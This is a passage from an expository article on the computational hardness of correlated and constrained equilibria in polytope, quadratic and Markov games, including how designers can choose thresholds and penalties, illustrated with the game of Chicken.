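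The proof starts with two players who each choose a point in a cube. Player 1 wants to match Player 2's point, and Player 2 wants to match $f(x)$, where $x$ is Player 1's point and $f$ is a given function. If neither player randomises, they are in equilibrium only at a fixed point, where $f(x) = x$. In a correlated equilibrium, the mediator may use several points, each of which is a weighted average of the values of $f$ at those points. The paper calls such a group of points a fixed set. For example, three points form a fixed set if $f$ maps the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third back to the first, even though none of them is a fixed point.

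The proof recovers a true fixed point by combining several slowed-down versions of $f$, each of which moves a point $x$ only a fraction of the way towards $f(x)$. The same weights must work for all the versions at once. This forces the points close together in at least one version, and one of them is then nearly fixed. OpenAI's model GPT-6.0 Astra produced this argument after the researchers had spent much of a year on the problem. A further step turns the game into a polytope game by replacing the players' quadratic payoffs with extra inequalities on their strategies.

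The same group had reached a weaker result in May 2026. The first version of *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) showed that finding correlated equilibria of certain games with quadratic payoffs is at least as hard as finding the fixed point of a contraction, a function that brings points closer together. It left the polytope case open. The October paper settled that case and strengthened the quadratic result to PPAD-hardness. The November revision of the May paper includes both results.

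In these results, each player's inequalities restrict only its own strategy, whatever the others do, so the results do not cover safety thresholds that link the players. A limit on crashes in Chicken cannot take this form, because whether an aggressive driver crashes depends on the other driver. Polytope games are hard because the number of strategies is enormous, while the earlier hardness results for coupled costs hold even when every action is listed.

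### Games with more than one step

Normal-form games are a special case of Markov games, so the hardness of finding constrained equilibria carries over to constrained Markov games. Without constraints, equilibria are not always as easy to compute in Markov games as in normal-form games. Anagnostides and colleagues report that correlated equilibria of unconstrained Markov games are efficiently computable when the number of steps and players is fixed. But *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) proves that finding an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete in discounted games that never end, even with two players, two actions each and only one player who affects the next state.

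*Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026) finds that correlation can lose its computational advantage even without cost thresholds. It considers network games with two actions and at most three neighbours per player, and studies correlated equilibria that meet an extra condition on expectations. Any such game can be modified so that the players' individual action frequencies at one of these equilibria of the modified game form an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original. The paper uses this to prove a hardness result for correlated equilibria of Markov games.

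### Trying many thresholds

A designer who is unsure where to set a threshold may want to compare several. For feasible correlated equilibria of a normal-form game, this takes little computation because each threshold requires only one linear programme. Averaging the equilibria found at two thresholds gives an equilibrium that meets the threshold halfway between them and any higher threshold.

Constrained equilibria are harder to reuse when the threshold changes. If there is one common threshold, players can randomise their deviations, and no equilibrium of the original game meets the threshold, then every constrained equilibrium has a cost exactly equal to the threshold. Tightening the threshold makes the policy infeasible, and loosening it lets some player gain by deviating. In Chicken, the policy that gives each player 7.5 is an equilibrium when the minimum total payoff is 15, but not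 when it is 14.9 or 15.1. Using the price grid described earlier to compare 100 thresholds would take about 100 million linear programmes. If the game has many constraints, each new combination of thresholds can be a new PPAD-hard problem.

It can be easier to choose the penalties first and then find which thresholds they work for. At fixed penalties, the correlated equilibria of the penalised game form a convex set, so with a single cost their expected costs fill an interval. Two linear programmes find the ends of the interval, and every threshold between them has a constrained equilibrium at those penalties. In Chicken, penalising each player 0.5 for every unit by which the total falls short of 16 gives a constrained equilibrium for every minimum total from 12.67 to 15.71.

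With several costs, a designer can still choose prices, solve one linear programme and set the thresholds equal to the resulting costs. The policy is then a constrained equilibrium for those thresholds. It is harder to find prices that lead to a combination of thresholds chosen in advance. Hardness results describe the worst cases, so a particular game may be much easier, but a designer who must meet limits set by someone else cannot count on that.
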